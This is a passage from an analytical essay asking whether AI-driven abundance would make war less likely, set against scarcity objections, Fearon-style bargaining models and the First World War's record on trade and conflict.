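The most common objection is that growth cannot multiply everything. The philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal states it in the title of a 2026 article, *The Mirage of Abundance: Why AI Cannot End Scarcity and Implications for AI Risk*. His research concerns goods whose supply is hard or impossible to increase, such as pristine nature, urban housing, attractive jobs and high status. The economist Fred Hirsch, who coined the term "positional goods", used it for scarce goods in fixed or nearly fixed supply, a usage Tyssedal defends in *What is a positional good?* (2025). It covers more than competition for status, since a plot of land can be scarce even if nobody wants it to outdo a neighbour.

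*AI and the Economy* (2026) makes a similar division, arguing that information, design and analysis could become very cheap while land, energy, physical resources and human time stay limited. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) adds that physical space is likely to rise in value as the economy grows, because nobody can make more of it while other inputs multiply.

This is a problem for Drexler's example of the South China Sea. If machines can produce nearly everything except location, disputed islands and straits may be among the few things that growth makes more valuable. Suppose a state would give 1% of its annual income for an island and expects a war over it to cost 5%. If its income rises a thousandfold and both percentages stay the same, the war is as unattractive as before. Abundance makes the war less attractive only if the island's percentage falls or the war's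 percentage rises. The island's percentage could plausibly fall if its value lies in fish or oil, because cheap energy and automated farms would provide substitutes. That is much less plausible for an island that a navy wants for its position, or one that voters regard as part of the homeland.

New scarcities could also appear, which is the main claim of *AI doesn't end scarcity. It relocates it* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026). The obvious candidates are advanced chips and the electricity to run them. Human attention is another, because people have the same number of hours however rich they become. Every government, church or company that wants their loyalty competes for those hours, and AI makes them easier to fill. Drexler grants in a footnote that a model based on resources would capture only one facet of reality, even if it counted attention as a resource.

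Some optimists extend the argument to values. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records one speaker's claim that the abundance from superintelligence would relax or eliminate zero-sum trade-offs between value systems. That could be true where two ways of life compete for funding or space. But if two peoples claim the same city as their capital, or one wants the other to live under its religious law, making both rich would not give either what it wants.

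Power is the hardest case for this argument, and Drexler concedes most of the problem. He is relaxed about status. He told his audience that billionaires could stay on top and build starships while the world's poorest had only orbital spacecraft, and he said he was serious. But he also said that people object to others having a great deal because the rich and secure tend to use their advantages at other people's expense. In the example, if B gets 100 of the 1,000 units, it is 200 times richer than before, but its neighbour, once its equal, is now nine times as strong.

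The fighting could also come later, or never be needed. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. They argue that the first country to reach the resources of the solar system could come to dominate the others without attacking them or making them poorer. This is Drexler's case in which A keeps all the growth. A rival that saw it coming would have a reason other than greed to act early.

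Drexler answers with the hope that better defences could make a poorer state safe beside a richer one. He thinks they would also offer a way out of the security dilemma, in which each side's defensive weapons look threatening to the other and an arms race follows. If he is wrong about defence, diminishing returns to wealth will not reassure B, because B fears losing its independence as well as its share.

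He also grants that religion, ethnicity, grievance and fear have long since become causes of war in their own right. Even if competition for resources vanished completely, he writes, "its effects would persist indefinitely". His position is therefore that abundance would weaken one important reason to fight, a more modest claim than the title of his subject suggests and a much easier one to defend.

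### Angell and Drexler compared

Angell's claim that war brings no economic gain was about economic facts, and later occupations provided evidence against it as a general rule. Drexler's claim that having most of a vast total would feel only slightly better than having a fair share is partly about preferences. Evidence that leaders care mainly about rank or control would refute it, but evidence that an occupier can extract wealth from a country would not.

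Angell's and Drexler's penalties for war also differ. Angell pointed to trade and credit that already existed, and a doubtful reader could look up the price of Belgian bonds. Drexler points to growth that has not happened yet, so a leader who does not expect it is back in the small case, with the 41% threshold. But leaders would not have to be fully convinced for the threshold to rise. Suppose A thinks there is a 10% chance of thousandfold growth and a 90% chance of growth by half, and has to choose before it finds out which will happen. With logarithmic utility, its threshold rises from 41% to 64%. If A thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, the threshold rises to 86%.

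This suits Drexler's plan, which relies less on persuasion than Angell's did. Angell hoped to teach the European public, and admitted that politicians who agreed with him could not act until the public agreed too. Drexler starts with what diplomats call track two, unofficial talks in which experts can discuss ideas that governments cannot yet take seriously. He wants them to prepare draft agreements and contingency plans that would appeal to both the American military and the Chinese Communist Party. Governments can file these away as advice for an unlikely future. He then expects reality to give "a hard shove", when AI is visibly about to transform production and the old assumptions collapse. Each government would then need to know that the others had understood too, so he wants the plans to circulate widely beforehand.

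The First World War was a severe shock to Europe and left many people believing that Angell had been right about its costs, yet Germany and Japan set out on new conquests within twenty years. Drexler could reply that nobody had a good alternative ready, which is the gap he wants to fill. But his timetable has a difficulty that Angell's did not. The shock must be strong enough to convince governments that the growth is real, and the same evidence will tend to show which of them is ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse's deal depends on the parties signing before they know who is ahead.

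## Bargaining models of wars that cost both sides

In Drexler's model a state either shares or attempts a grab, and nobody negotiates. Real governments usually make threats and offers before they fight, and many disputes end in a deal. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why they don't all end that way. War costs both sides lives and money whoever wins, so two governments that could foresee roughly how a war would go should prefer to settle on similar terms beforehand. Fearon pointed out that most explanations of war don't address this puzzle. Showing that a government expected to gain by fighting isn't enough, because a settlement could have given it the same gain without the losses.

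### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each. A would win a war for all of it with probability 0.6, and the war would cost each side 0.05. A can expect 0.55 from fighting (0.6 − 0.05) and B can expect 0.35 (0.4 − 0.05). Any peaceful division that gives A between 0.55 and 0.65 of the territory is better than war for both. If war cost each side 0.2, the range would run from 0.4 to 0.8.

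In general, both sides prefer a settlement to war if it gives A a share of the stakes between p − a and p + b, where p is A's chance of winning and a and b are A's and B's costs of fighting. Fearon showed that such settlements exist whenever war costs something, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and the two can divide the stakes as finely as they want.

In both the trade and AI arguments, this range widens because states would lose more in a war. But its width depends on those losses relative to the stakes, so, as with the disputed island discussed earlier, growth widens the range only if the losses from war grow faster than the value of what the two states are disputing. That could happen in a dispute over a fishing ground, if a war would halt a boom in the rest of the economy. It is less likely if the dispute is about who will control the new wealth.

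Even the narrow range contains many deals that both sides would prefer to war, so small expected losses from fighting are not enough to explain why a war happens. Fearon thought that rational governments could miss all of these deals because they hide what they know, cannot make believable promises, or cannot divide what they are disputing.

### Hidden strength and bluffing

Suppose A and B each believe they have a 0.6 chance of winning a war over a territory. If fighting would cost each side 0.05 of the territory's value, each insists on at least 0.55 of it, and no division can satisfy both. If it would cost each side 0.2, each would accept 0.4, which leaves 0.2 to bargain over. The higher the costs of war, the more overconfident the two sides can be and still have a division they both prefer to fighting.

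If two governments' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1, they cannot both be right, so rational governments ought to share what they know. Fearon argues that they have good reasons not to. A weak state can get better terms by pretending to be strong, and a strong one may want to keep its plans secret. Before the Russo-Japanese war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan's superior intelligence service had given it a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in Northeast Asia and a plan to exploit them. Sharing this might have persuaded the Tsar to concede more over Korea and Manchuria, but it would also have helped his army prepare.

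The same difficulty arises when the two sides agree about the odds but A does not know how much B wants to avoid a war. A larger demand gets A more if B accepts, but B is more likely to reject it and fight, and A will often accept some risk of war to get more. B can say that it will fight, but it would say so even if it were bluffing, so A learns little. To convince A, B has to do something a bluffing state would avoid, such as mobilising its army, and that can itself make war more likely.

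### Promises a stronger state won't keep

War can also break out when neither side is hiding anything. Suppose A and B have one unit to divide in each of ten periods, and a war would decide who gets everything from then on. B would win a war now with probability 0.4, but A is growing stronger, so from the next period B's chance falls to 0.1.

If B fights now, it can expect 4 units minus its costs. If it waits, the most A can give it today is the whole of the first unit. After that, B could expect only 0.9 units from a war over the remaining nine, minus its costs. If war costs B more than 0.9 units, its threat to fight is no longer believable, and A can keep everything. Waiting then gives B at most 1 unit, so B fights now unless war would cost it more than 3 of the 10 units. (If war costs less than 0.9, B can extract a little later on, but it still does better by fighting at once.)

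If B could rely on A to hand over those 0.9 units anyway, a cost of 2.1 would be enough to keep the peace. The threshold is higher because a stronger A will exploit B's fear of the cost.

If war costs each side 2 units, B can expect 2 from fighting and A can expect 4, after those costs. If A instead gave B three-tenths of every unit, B would get 3 and A would get 7. Both would prefer this, but both know that A would stop sharing once it was strong. Fearon concluded that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect its rival to attack.

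Multiplying every value in this example by 1,000, including the cost of war, doesn't change the outcome. B still fights unless war would cost it more than 3,000 of the 10,000 units.

The AI abundance argument instead assumes that a war would prevent much of the growth. Suppose each of the nine later periods will be worth 1,000 units if there is peace but only 1 if there is a war, and that war costs B 1 unit. Fighting now gives B 3 units on average. If B waits, A has no reason to give it anything later, so B gets 1 unit and should fight, even though this destroys nearly 9,000 units. A could prevent the war with a believable promise of slightly more than 2 units, or about 0.02% of the later wealth. Without the growth, A would have to promise more than 2 of the 9 later units, or about 22%. If the winner of a war would inherit the growth, B would want about 40% of it. Abundance that depends on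 peace therefore greatly reduces the share of later wealth that A must promise, and a government might well keep such a small promise to protect its reputation, though nothing in the model obliges it to.

B does badly in this example, where A makes all the offers, but war can also break out when the declining state makes them, as Powell (2006) shows with a similar model in *War as a Commitment Problem*. War follows in that model if power shifts by more than the total that peace would save. If the two states are patient and the declining state's chance of winning is about to fall by 0.3, this condition implies war if fighting would destroy less than about 23% of what they are dividing.

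Fearon noted some ways to avoid a war caused by a shift in power. The rising state can give away some of what makes it stronger, and European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals take compensating gains. The declining state could keep its bargaining power if it could somehow commit itself to fighting later rather than giving in.

### Stakes that nobody can divide

Some disputes seem to allow only two outcomes, such as which prince will take a throne. War could then be rational if neither outcome fell within the bargaining range. Fearon thought this was possible in principle but rarely the cause of war, because states can pay each other or trade concessions on other issues. Eighteenth-century princes often bought and sold land, and the United States bought Alaska from Russia. Such deals have since become much harder because nationalism makes them difficult for politicians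 to defend at home, not because of anything about the land itself.

Powell argued that indivisible stakes are really another commitment problem. If A has a 0.6 chance of winning a city in a war, the two states could instead draw lots that give A the same chance, and both would avoid the losses from fighting. But they can't commit to accepting the result, because the loser could still go to war.

Being richer could help states avoid war even if everything else stayed the same, because a wealthy state can afford a larger payment to a rival that gives up its claim, and the rival can spend the money on other things it wants. The payment won't help if the rival's voters would regard accepting it as treason.

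### Does a costlier war embolden the other side?

The drawback of the wider range is that A can demand more before B prefers to fight. A can demand up to 0.65 when war costs each side 0.05, and up to 0.8 when war costs each side 0.2. The political scientist James Morrow made this objection to the commercial peace in 1999, arguing that anything that makes one state more reluctant to fight encourages the other to demand more, so trade should have only a modest effect on war.

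*Investing in the Peace* (Gartzke, Li and Boehmer 2001) gives an example in which the two effects cancel out. Two states dispute $100 and have equal chances of winning a war. War would cost A $20 and B between $0 and $40, but A does not know B's exact cost. Gartzke and colleagues have A offer B $30, which B refuses if its cost is below $20. If each state also gets $10 from trade that a war would end, A offers only $20, because B will accept less to keep the trade. B still refuses if its cost is below $20, so trade changes the terms of peace without making war less likely.

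But $30 is not A's best offer in this example. If all of B's possible costs are equally likely, A does best by offering $40, which leaves a 25% chance of war. When both would lose $10 of trade, A's best offer is still $40, and now B always accepts. When only B would lose the $10, A cuts its offer to $35 and the chance of war falls to 12.5%. So, at least in this example, A offers less when only B has more to lose, but the risk of war still falls. The more dependent side gets a smaller share.

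Gartzke and colleagues allow an exception for wars so costly that a state would rather concede everything at stake. They think economic ties rarely matter that much, and give nuclear war as an example of something that does. A believer in AI abundance could reply that losing a thousandfold expansion would also matter that much. But states that would never choose such a war can still compete by taking steps that raise the risk of one, as the strategist Thomas Schelling argued about nuclear crises.

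### Markets as a way to show resolve

Gartzke and colleagues still think economic ties promote peace, but for a different reason. Open markets let a state show that it is serious without using its army. A government that lets a crisis frighten investors, or cuts a valuable financial link, accepts economic losses that a bluffing government would rather avoid. The other side learns that its opponent is determined and makes a better offer.

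For economic ties to help a state show its resolve, the government has to be able to interrupt the exchange, and the damage should fall on both sides. Gartzke and colleagues compare a state that harms only itself to a man who cuts off his own limb to prove his resolve. He convinces his opponent but then has to bargain without the limb. They think capital markets are better than trade for showing resolve, because investors react quickly to political risk while merchants sometimes keep trading with the enemy.

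One of their examples is the Suez crisis of 1956. Britain and France attacked Egypt on 31 October after its president nationalised the canal. On 5 November the American government began to sell pounds, and the Treasury secretary told Britain that unless it withdrew, the selling would continue and it would get no help from the International Monetary Fund. Britain ordered a ceasefire the next day. The episode shows that financial ties can replace threats of force between allies. But most of the cost fell on Britain, so the American pressure looks as much like coercion as a signal of resolve, and the ties had not stopped the invasion.

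This kind of signalling requires existing ties that a government can damage a little at a time. A state cannot show its resolve by sacrificing some of next decade's AI growth. It could suspend a joint project or chip supplies, but it would then be using today's interdependence rather than the promised abundance.

### Expecting to lose the trade

Copeland's trade expectations theory is also about the future. *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016) discusses the book in which he tests it on 40 periods of crisis and war among great powers between 1790 and 1991. In Copeland's account, leaders care about commerce mainly because it supports national power. A dependent state that expects to lose access to markets or materials therefore also expects to decline, which makes fighting now more attractive than fighting later. Efforts to reduce dependence can make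 this worse, because each state reads the other's precautions as a sign that trade will end. Copeland calls this a trade-security spiral.

The ten-period example suggests why a supplier's promise to keep selling may not calm such fears. The supplier may be tempted to use the buyer's dependence later. The economists Roberto Bonfatti and Kevin O'Rourke have modelled a rising country that needs an imported resource to make both weapons and consumer goods, and an established power that could blockade it in a war. If the rising country expects to need more and more imports, waiting weakens it even though its economy is growing, so it may prefer to fight early. They cite Japan's search for self-sufficiency in raw materials before the Second World War, and the embargoes that followed, as an example, but they do not claim that the mechanism explains the war.

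Gartzke (2017), in *Theoretical and Methodological Reflections on Economic Interdependence and War*, is not convinced that Copeland's theory is new. He argues that past costs cannot deter anyone, so every argument about the opportunity cost of war is already about future trade. Benjamin Fordham, a reviewer in the roundtable, similarly thinks that expected trade is the proper measure of that opportunity cost and that researchers use current trade as a stand-in.

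Gartzke also argues that looking ahead does not remove the realists' worry about relative power. If A and B both foresee that trade will make A stronger relative to B, then B has a reason to dislike the trade however much it earns. If they foresee different things, war depends on how leaders form their beliefs, and Gartzke thinks Copeland says too little about that. He also objects that Copeland looks mostly at rivals, when trade may promote peace mainly by keeping countries from becoming rivals at all. Fordham adds that the book leaves out peaceful relationships such as the one between Britain and the United States after their dispute of 1895–96 over Venezuela's border.

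Gartzke and Fordham are probably right that Copeland's theory refines the older argument instead of replacing it, but the refinement is important for AI. Two pairs of states can trade the same amount today but have opposite expectations about future trade, so current trade can be a bad guide to what restrains them. The theory implies that the wealth promised by AI will restrain a state only if it expects to receive some of it. A state that expects its rival to keep the technology could instead see a reason for war.

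### Alliances, arms and trade

These models all have two states, but countries can also protect themselves by finding allies. Jackson and Nei (2015), in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, studied which patterns of alliances could last. In their model, a group of countries can attack if one of them is allied with all the others. The victim's allies outside the group defend it. Alliances cost a little to maintain. A network is stable if no group can attack successfully, no two countries could make a successful attack possible by becoming allies, and every alliance is necessary for its members' safety.

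Jackson and Nei proved that no network with any alliances in it meets all of these conditions, however strength is distributed. Roughly, a country that would be safe even if its enemies found another ally has more protection than it needs. It drops an alliance to save the expense, and as others do the same, some country becomes vulnerable. Only a world without alliances can be stable, and only if even the weakest country can hold off any two others. Nuclear weapons could make that possible if every country had them, but they do not explain the world since 1950. Few countries have nuclear weapons, and the average country has about ten alliances, up from two or three before 1950.

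Trade changes the result in two ways. Countries keep alliances they don't need for defence because the alliances bring trade, and the extra allies deter attackers. Countries also lose trade if they conquer a partner, so partners don't attack each other when each attacker's share of the spoils would be worth less than the lost trade. In that case, if all countries are equally strong and each has ten trading allies, the network is stable as long as attackers need to be at least about 22% stronger than defenders to win.

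Jackson and Nei describe trade as necessary but not sufficient for stability. It is necessary only within their model, where trade is the only reason besides defence to keep an alliance. Shared ideology or a subsidy from a rich ally could also give countries a reason to keep one. Wealth that comes without trade would not help, because it adds to the spoils of war without giving anyone a reason to keep an ally. Much of the growth Drexler describes could be of this kind, although the model also allows for wealth that a conqueror would find hard to carry off.

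Trade can also affect how much countries arm. *Interstate Conflict and International Trade* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025), a working paper that surveys economic models of the subject, describes three channels. The first is the price of whatever is in dispute. If two countries contest some land and start exporting goods that need a lot of land, the land becomes more valuable and both arm more, sometimes so much that they end up poorer than without trade. If they import such goods instead, they arm less.

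The second channel is the prices that rivals charge each other. A country that seizes land from its supplier reduces the supplier's output and so pays more for its own imports, which gives it a reason to arm less. Rivals that sell the same product to other countries have a reason to arm more, because each gains when the other produces less.

The third channel, income, is the closest to the AI case. Trade makes both countries richer, and each spends some of the gain on weapons. In the model, the smaller country gains proportionally more and puts a larger share of its gain into arms, so the larger country's lead shrinks. The larger country can end up worse off than without trade, even though it is still richer and stronger.

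Arming can also become a reason for war, because a decisive victory would let the winner stop paying for it. Suppose two equal rivals each receive 0.5 units in each of ten periods and spend 0.1 units of that on arms. Peace leaves each with 4 units. War gives each an even chance of winning all 10 units with no need to arm afterwards, which is worth 5 units minus the cost of war, so each would fight if war cost it less than 1 unit. Garfinkel and Syropoulos find that this temptation is strongest between countries of similar size, which have to arm most heavily against each other, and that it disappears if war is destructive enough. Growth would weaken the temptation if military spending rose more slowly than income, but would leave it unchanged if military spending and the cost of war both rose in proportion to income.

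## The First World War as a test

Critics of the commercial peace cite 1914 more often than any other year. Trade and investment across Europe's borders had grown for four decades before the countries responsible for most of that growth fought a war that killed more than ten million people. Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Trading on Preconceptions*, note that even prominent supporters of the thesis have treated the war as an unfortunate contradiction. Their 1913 figures, which combine exports and imports, show how much the future enemies traded with each other.

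| Pair | Share of the first country's trade | Share of the second country's trade |
|---|---|---|
| Germany and Russia | 13.5% | 45.5% |
| Britain and Germany | 10.0% | 11.8% |
| France and Germany | 11.7% | 7.0% |
| Germany and Austria-Hungary | 9.3% | 37.0% |
| Austria-Hungary and Russia | 4.2% | 3.5% |

By 4 August 1914 Germany was at war with Britain, France and Russia, which together accounted for about a third of its foreign trade. Its total foreign trade was worth about 38% of its national product, so trade with these three countries was worth roughly 12% of national product. The prospect of losing that much trade should have restrained the German government, if the opportunity cost of war ever restrains governments.

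### Peace in the west, war in the Balkans

Gartzke and Lupu think 1914 is weak evidence against the idea that trade promotes peace, because some parts of Europe had much closer economic ties than others. Britain, France and Germany traded heavily and invested in each other's economies, and Russia depended on all three. Austria-Hungary's ties were mostly with Germany. The Ottoman Empire and the Balkan states that had broken away from it did little business with each other or with the powers on their borders.

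The two groups handled crises very differently between 1871 and 1913. In 1893 Britain let France take a large piece of Siam, a British client, rather than confront the French. In 1898 British and French troops faced each other for several months at Fashoda on the upper Nile, until France withdrew. In 1904 the Russian navy fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea after mistaking them for Japanese warships, and Britain did not retaliate, although it was allied with Japan. Germany backed down to France over Morocco after the crises of 1905 and 1911. France wanted Alsace and Lorraine back from Germany, and the two countries had detailed plans for invading each other, but they stayed at peace for more than forty years. Crises in the Balkans, by contrast, led to wars in 1876, 1877, 1885, 1897, 1912 and 1913.

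The war of 1914 also started in the Balkans, between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. Gartzke and Lupu blame the alliances for its spread. In 1909 Russia gave way over Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia after Germany threatened war. In 1912 Germany declined to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia, and Russia told France it would not fight even if Austria-Hungary attacked. Each retreat made the next one more embarrassing, so Germany and Russia tied themselves more tightly to their allies to look resolute. Each also had reason to expect the other to back down again. The German foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, said that the more energetically Germany supported Austria-Hungary, the quieter Russia would remain.

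Gartzke and Lupu compare this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Trade made the game more dangerous in one respect, because each side expected the other to back down rather than lose so much, as Morrow's objection to the commercial peace would predict. Austria-Hungary, which made the decision to start the fighting, had less trade to lose than its patron, Germany.

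The argument explains why the war began in the Balkans rather than in western Europe, but is less convincing on why it spread across Europe. Germany and Russia traded more with each other than any other pair in the data, yet they were the first great powers to go to war with each other. Russia, with 45% of its trade at stake, mobilised before Germany did. If alliances could outweigh ties that strong, trade was not a dependable restraint.

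The weak trade between Austria-Hungary and Serbia was also partly a result of their hostility. Serbia sold much of its livestock to Austria-Hungary until 1906. Austria-Hungary then refused Serbian animals, in what became known as the Pig War, because Serbia had begun to buy more from France and had formed a customs union with Bulgaria. Serbia found other customers. A researcher who looked only at trade in 1913 might blame the First World War on the lack of trade between the two countries, though their earlier quarrel explains it better.

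The two sets of states were also quarrelling over different things. Morocco was a prize for France and Germany, but Austria-Hungary's leaders thought Serbian nationalism could break up their empire. Gartzke and Lupu partly answer this by noting that the rivalries among the western powers were also bitter and had produced major wars before. They add that Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, which were closely connected to the European economy, stayed out of the war, while Bulgaria, Greece, Portugal, Romania and Turkey, which had much weaker connections, joined it later. Denmark stayed neutral despite an unresolved territorial dispute with Germany. But small countries next to Germany had strong military reasons to stay out, and Spain, which was poor and weakly connected, stayed out too.

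### Ties as a source of danger

Nearly every account of this period discusses the Moroccan crisis of 1911, but people draw opposite lessons from it. Germany had sent a gunboat to Agadir to protest France's attempt to take full control of Morocco. French lenders pulled short-term loans out of Berlin, the stock exchange fell sharply, and German financiers asked their government to reduce the tension. Germany backed down. Gartzke and Lupu see this as strong evidence that economic ties helped prevent a war, though the historian they cite also points to Germany's relatively weak navy and the limited interest that Austria-Hungary and Russia had in Morocco.

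The historian William Mulligan argues in *The Fraying Bonds of Peace* that the economic ties that had kept the peace in 1911 helped to produce the arms race that followed. He thinks these ties did restrain governments for decades, but every benefit came with a vulnerability, and after 1911 the states that felt economically vulnerable turned increasingly to military force to compensate. As Duncan Weldon explains in Engelsberg Ideas' *Did globalisation cause the First World War?*, Germany responded to its humiliation in the 1911 settlement partly by expanding its army. French governments steered loans towards building up the Russian and Serbian armies. British planners studied how to use their navy and their position in world finance to wreck the German economy in a future war.

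Copeland's trade expectations theory gives a more specific version of the German worry. He argues that German leaders saw that their industries needed more and more foreign ore, food and oil, and doubted that Britain, France and Russia, with their empires and tariffs, would keep trading on reasonable terms. Germany could therefore trade heavily in 1913 while its leaders were deeply pessimistic about trade ten years later. The iron ore of Longwy-Briey, in north-eastern France, illustrates how hard this is to prove. Before the war, German firms got the ore peacefully by financing French mines, and French and German industrialists cooperated willingly. In September 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, approved a list of war aims that included annexing the Briey field. Copeland's supporters can point to the list, but it was drawn up after the war had begun, when governments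 list everything they might want. In July, the Germans had talked much more about Russia's army than about ore.

Tariffs gave Germany some grounds for pessimism. European trade had grown since the 1860s mostly because steamships and railways made it cheaper to move goods, even as many governments raised tariffs. The political scientists Patrick McDonald and Kevin Sweeney, whom Gartzke and Lupu discuss, therefore measure protection instead of trade volume. They found that between 1865 and 1914 states with lower barriers were less prone to conflict, and they note that Germany and Russia raised tariffs against each other in the years before the war. Some who gained from these policies also wanted a tough foreign policy. Prussian landowners, who relied on subsidies to sell grain in western Russia, supported an aggressive line against Russia during a press quarrel in the first half of 1914.

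Gartzke and Lupu object that governments often raise tariffs because relations are already bad, so the tariffs may be a symptom of the hostility that led to war. The criticism is fair, but it applies to trade volumes too, as the Pig War shows. Britain is also a problem for the tariff argument, since it was the great power most committed to free trade and fought from the first week.

David Rowe, another political scientist, goes further and argues that globalization helped cause the war. *World Economic Expansion and National Security in Pre–World War I Europe* starts from the idea that cheaper trade changes who earns what inside each country, and so which political coalitions can form. In the standard theory Rowe uses, trade raises the incomes of people who supply whatever a country has in abundance. Industrial western Europe had many workers relative to its farmland, so trade should have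 raised wages and hurt landowners. Armies would then have had to compete with factories for men, and the landowning class that supplied many of their officers would have lost influence.

Defenders of the commercial peace would welcome all of this because it constrains governments. In *The Tragedy of Liberalism*, Rowe (2005) replies that the conclusion that globalization brings peace is "not just premature, it is wrong". One flaw he finds is the assumption that stopping states from threatening or using force always makes the world safer (quoted in First Things' *Globalization and peace*). A state that wants to keep the peace may need a large army to deter an attacker, and if it cannot raise one, a rival may be tempted to strike or an ally may panic.

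Rowe's mechanism is plausible for Britain, which had no conscription and could send only a small force to the continent in 1914. It fits the other powers less well, since both France and Germany passed laws to enlarge their armies in 1913. Germany did train a smaller share of its young men than France, which worried its generals. But this was partly because conservative officers did not want to fill the army with socialist recruits and middle-class officers, which had little to do with the price of labour.

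### What investors and ministers expected

Angell relied on financiers to see the cost of war and warn their governments. In *Earning from History?*, Ferguson (2008) used the financial press and government bond prices to find out when investors saw the war coming. The first mention of any financial danger from the Balkan crisis that he found in the English-language press appeared in the *Times* on 22 July, more than three weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand.

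Bond prices show the same pattern. British consols, the safest bonds of the time, yielded 3.38% on 5 June and 3.33% on 24 July. Russian bonds yielded 4.13% every week in between. Only Austrian yields rose noticeably, from 4.65% on 10 July to 5.00% two weeks later, as one would expect if investors foresaw another local war in the Balkans. Over the next week, the yield on consols jumped to 3.55%, so their price fell by about 6%, and the interest rate on short-term commercial bills in London nearly doubled to 5%.

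Most people who wrote about the subject had long expected a great war to be terrible for investors. Ferguson (2005), in *Political Risk and the International Bond Market*, points out that *The Economist* described the likely panic in 1885, and Bloch predicted that securities would fall by between 25% and 50%. If investors in July 1914 had believed Bloch and thought there was a 10% chance of a great war, they should have marked consols down by between 2.5% and 5%, raising the yield from 3.33% to between 3.42% and 3.51%. That rise would have been visible, because the yield had not gone above 3.39% in the previous seven weeks. If they had expected a fall of only 10%, the same chance of war would have raised the yield by about 0.03 points, too little to notice. The calm therefore shows that investors thought a ruinous war was very unlikely, but not that they had ruled out war.

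Why investors were so calm is still unclear. Political news shook the London bond market much more before 1880 than afterwards. In *Political risk and the international bond market*, the published version of the same study, Ferguson (2006) considers whether the gold standard, financial integration or changes in government budgets explain this, and finds the growing separation of national bond markets a better explanation. But he does not think it explains why London was so slow to react in July 1914. Investors may have drawn the wrong lesson from the earlier crises, since all of them had ended without a war between great powers.

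The panic that followed was close to what Angell had described. Foreign debtors stopped paying London, brokers who had borrowed to buy shares failed, banks called in their loans, and people queued at the Bank of England to exchange banknotes for gold. Every stock exchange on the continent had closed by 30 July, and London and New York closed the next day. But governments contained the panic. Britain postponed the payment of debts, issued new paper money, and on 13 August guaranteed the Bank of England against losses on the bills it bought. By the end of 1914 consols were down 9.3% and French government bonds 13.2%, which were serious losses but far below Bloch's range. Angell had been right that war would stop the credit system, but he had not allowed for how quickly a government at war could suspend the system's rules.

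Officials were more aware of the danger than bond investors were. On 22 July a Russian diplomat in Berlin warned a German colleague that German investors would pay for Austria's policy through losses on their securities. The next day the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the Austrian ambassador that a war among four great powers would probably bring down European credit and industry. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, wrote at the end of the month that such a war would destroy the civilisation of most of Europe for decades. Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, later recalled Moltke telling him that spring that Russia would finish rearming within two or three years and that Germany ought to fight while it still had a chance of winning.

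Rosecrance, following Angell, argued that European leaders misjudged both the value of their trade and the cost of fighting. More recent work on the German archives makes this hard to believe of Moltke and his colleagues. According to Lieber's *The New History of World War I* (2007), that work shows that German leaders understood what a modern war would be like and did not lose control of events. Lieber thinks they saw an opportunity to start a war they wanted. Gartzke and Lupu think Germany was trying to frighten Russia into backing down and, once Russia had mobilised, judged immediate war to be its least bad remaining choice.

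Historians have argued about German intentions for a century, but the dispute matters less for the trade thesis than one might expect, because neither Lieber's account nor Gartzke and Lupu's attributes the war to ignorance of its economic cost. If Lieber is right, German leaders accepted the economic loss for their security or ambitions. If Gartzke and Lupu are right, German leaders misjudged what Russia would do, and more information about the cost of war would not have corrected that mistake.

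Gartzke and Lupu also doubt that Germany attacked out of fear of decline, because it was a rising power. But a country can rise relative to some rivals while declining relative to another. Germany's economy had been gaining on Britain's and France's for decades, while Russia had more than twice Germany's population and was building railways to its western border with French money. Moltke's comment was about Russia, and his reasoning fits Fearon's account of a declining state.

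Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament on 3 August 1914 that Britain would suffer only a little more by joining the war than by standing aside, because the fighting would stop its trade with the continent either way. The prospect of losing valuable trade can discourage a country from starting a war, but it gives little reason to stay out of one that has already begun.

### How much trade the war destroyed

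Grey's estimate can be compared with the trade figures, but the two main studies seem to disagree. In *Commerce and Conflict*, Gowa and Hicks (2015) built a new dataset of wartime trade and found that the belligerents replaced much of their lost trade by turning to other partners. The belligerents paid more or got worse goods, but adjusting cost them little compared with the rest of the war. Gowa and Hicks conclude that 1914 is not the glaring exception people think, because trade deters a state from war only to the extent that it lacks other markets.

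Glick and Taylor's *Collateral Damage* (2005) compares how much pairs of countries traded during and after wars with how much they would normally have traded, given the size of their economies and other characteristics. The data cover 1870 to 1997. Trade between enemies collapsed and took years to recover, so including the later years made the estimated total loss three or four times as large as counting only the war years. Neutral countries lost heavily too. For the First World War, Glick and Taylor estimate that lost trade cost about twice as much as lost human capital, meaning the economic value of the people who were killed or disabled.

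The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Glick and Taylor add up losses across the whole world, including those in the years after the armistice, and compare them with the value of lost lives. Gowa and Hicks look at how the belligerents coped during the war, and include the enormous cost of waging it in their comparison. A government deciding whether to fight in 1914 cared mostly about its own losses over the next few years. The losses of neutral countries and the trade that had still not returned in 1923 were real, but they probably had little influence on anyone's decision.

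Access to other markets also varied widely. Britain controlled the sea routes and could buy from the United States and its own empire, while Germany faced a naval blockade. By Gowa and Hicks's reasoning, trade should therefore have restrained Germany more than Britain. If they are right, the war does not show that the commercial peace failed in 1914, but only because trade among the great powers was a weak restraint to begin with.

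Enemies also kept trading. Britain did not end all legal trade with its enemies until 1 October 1918, six weeks before the armistice. At the start of the war it banned only about a fifth of the goods it would eventually ban, and after a year about half were still legal. The first bans covered goods an enemy could use at once, such as ammunition, aeroplanes and surgical bandages. They did not cover machine guns or tools for digging trenches, because the British did not expect these to matter. In early 1915, when British leaders realised that the western front had reached a stalemate, they began to ban many more products, since Germany would now have time to turn them into military strength.

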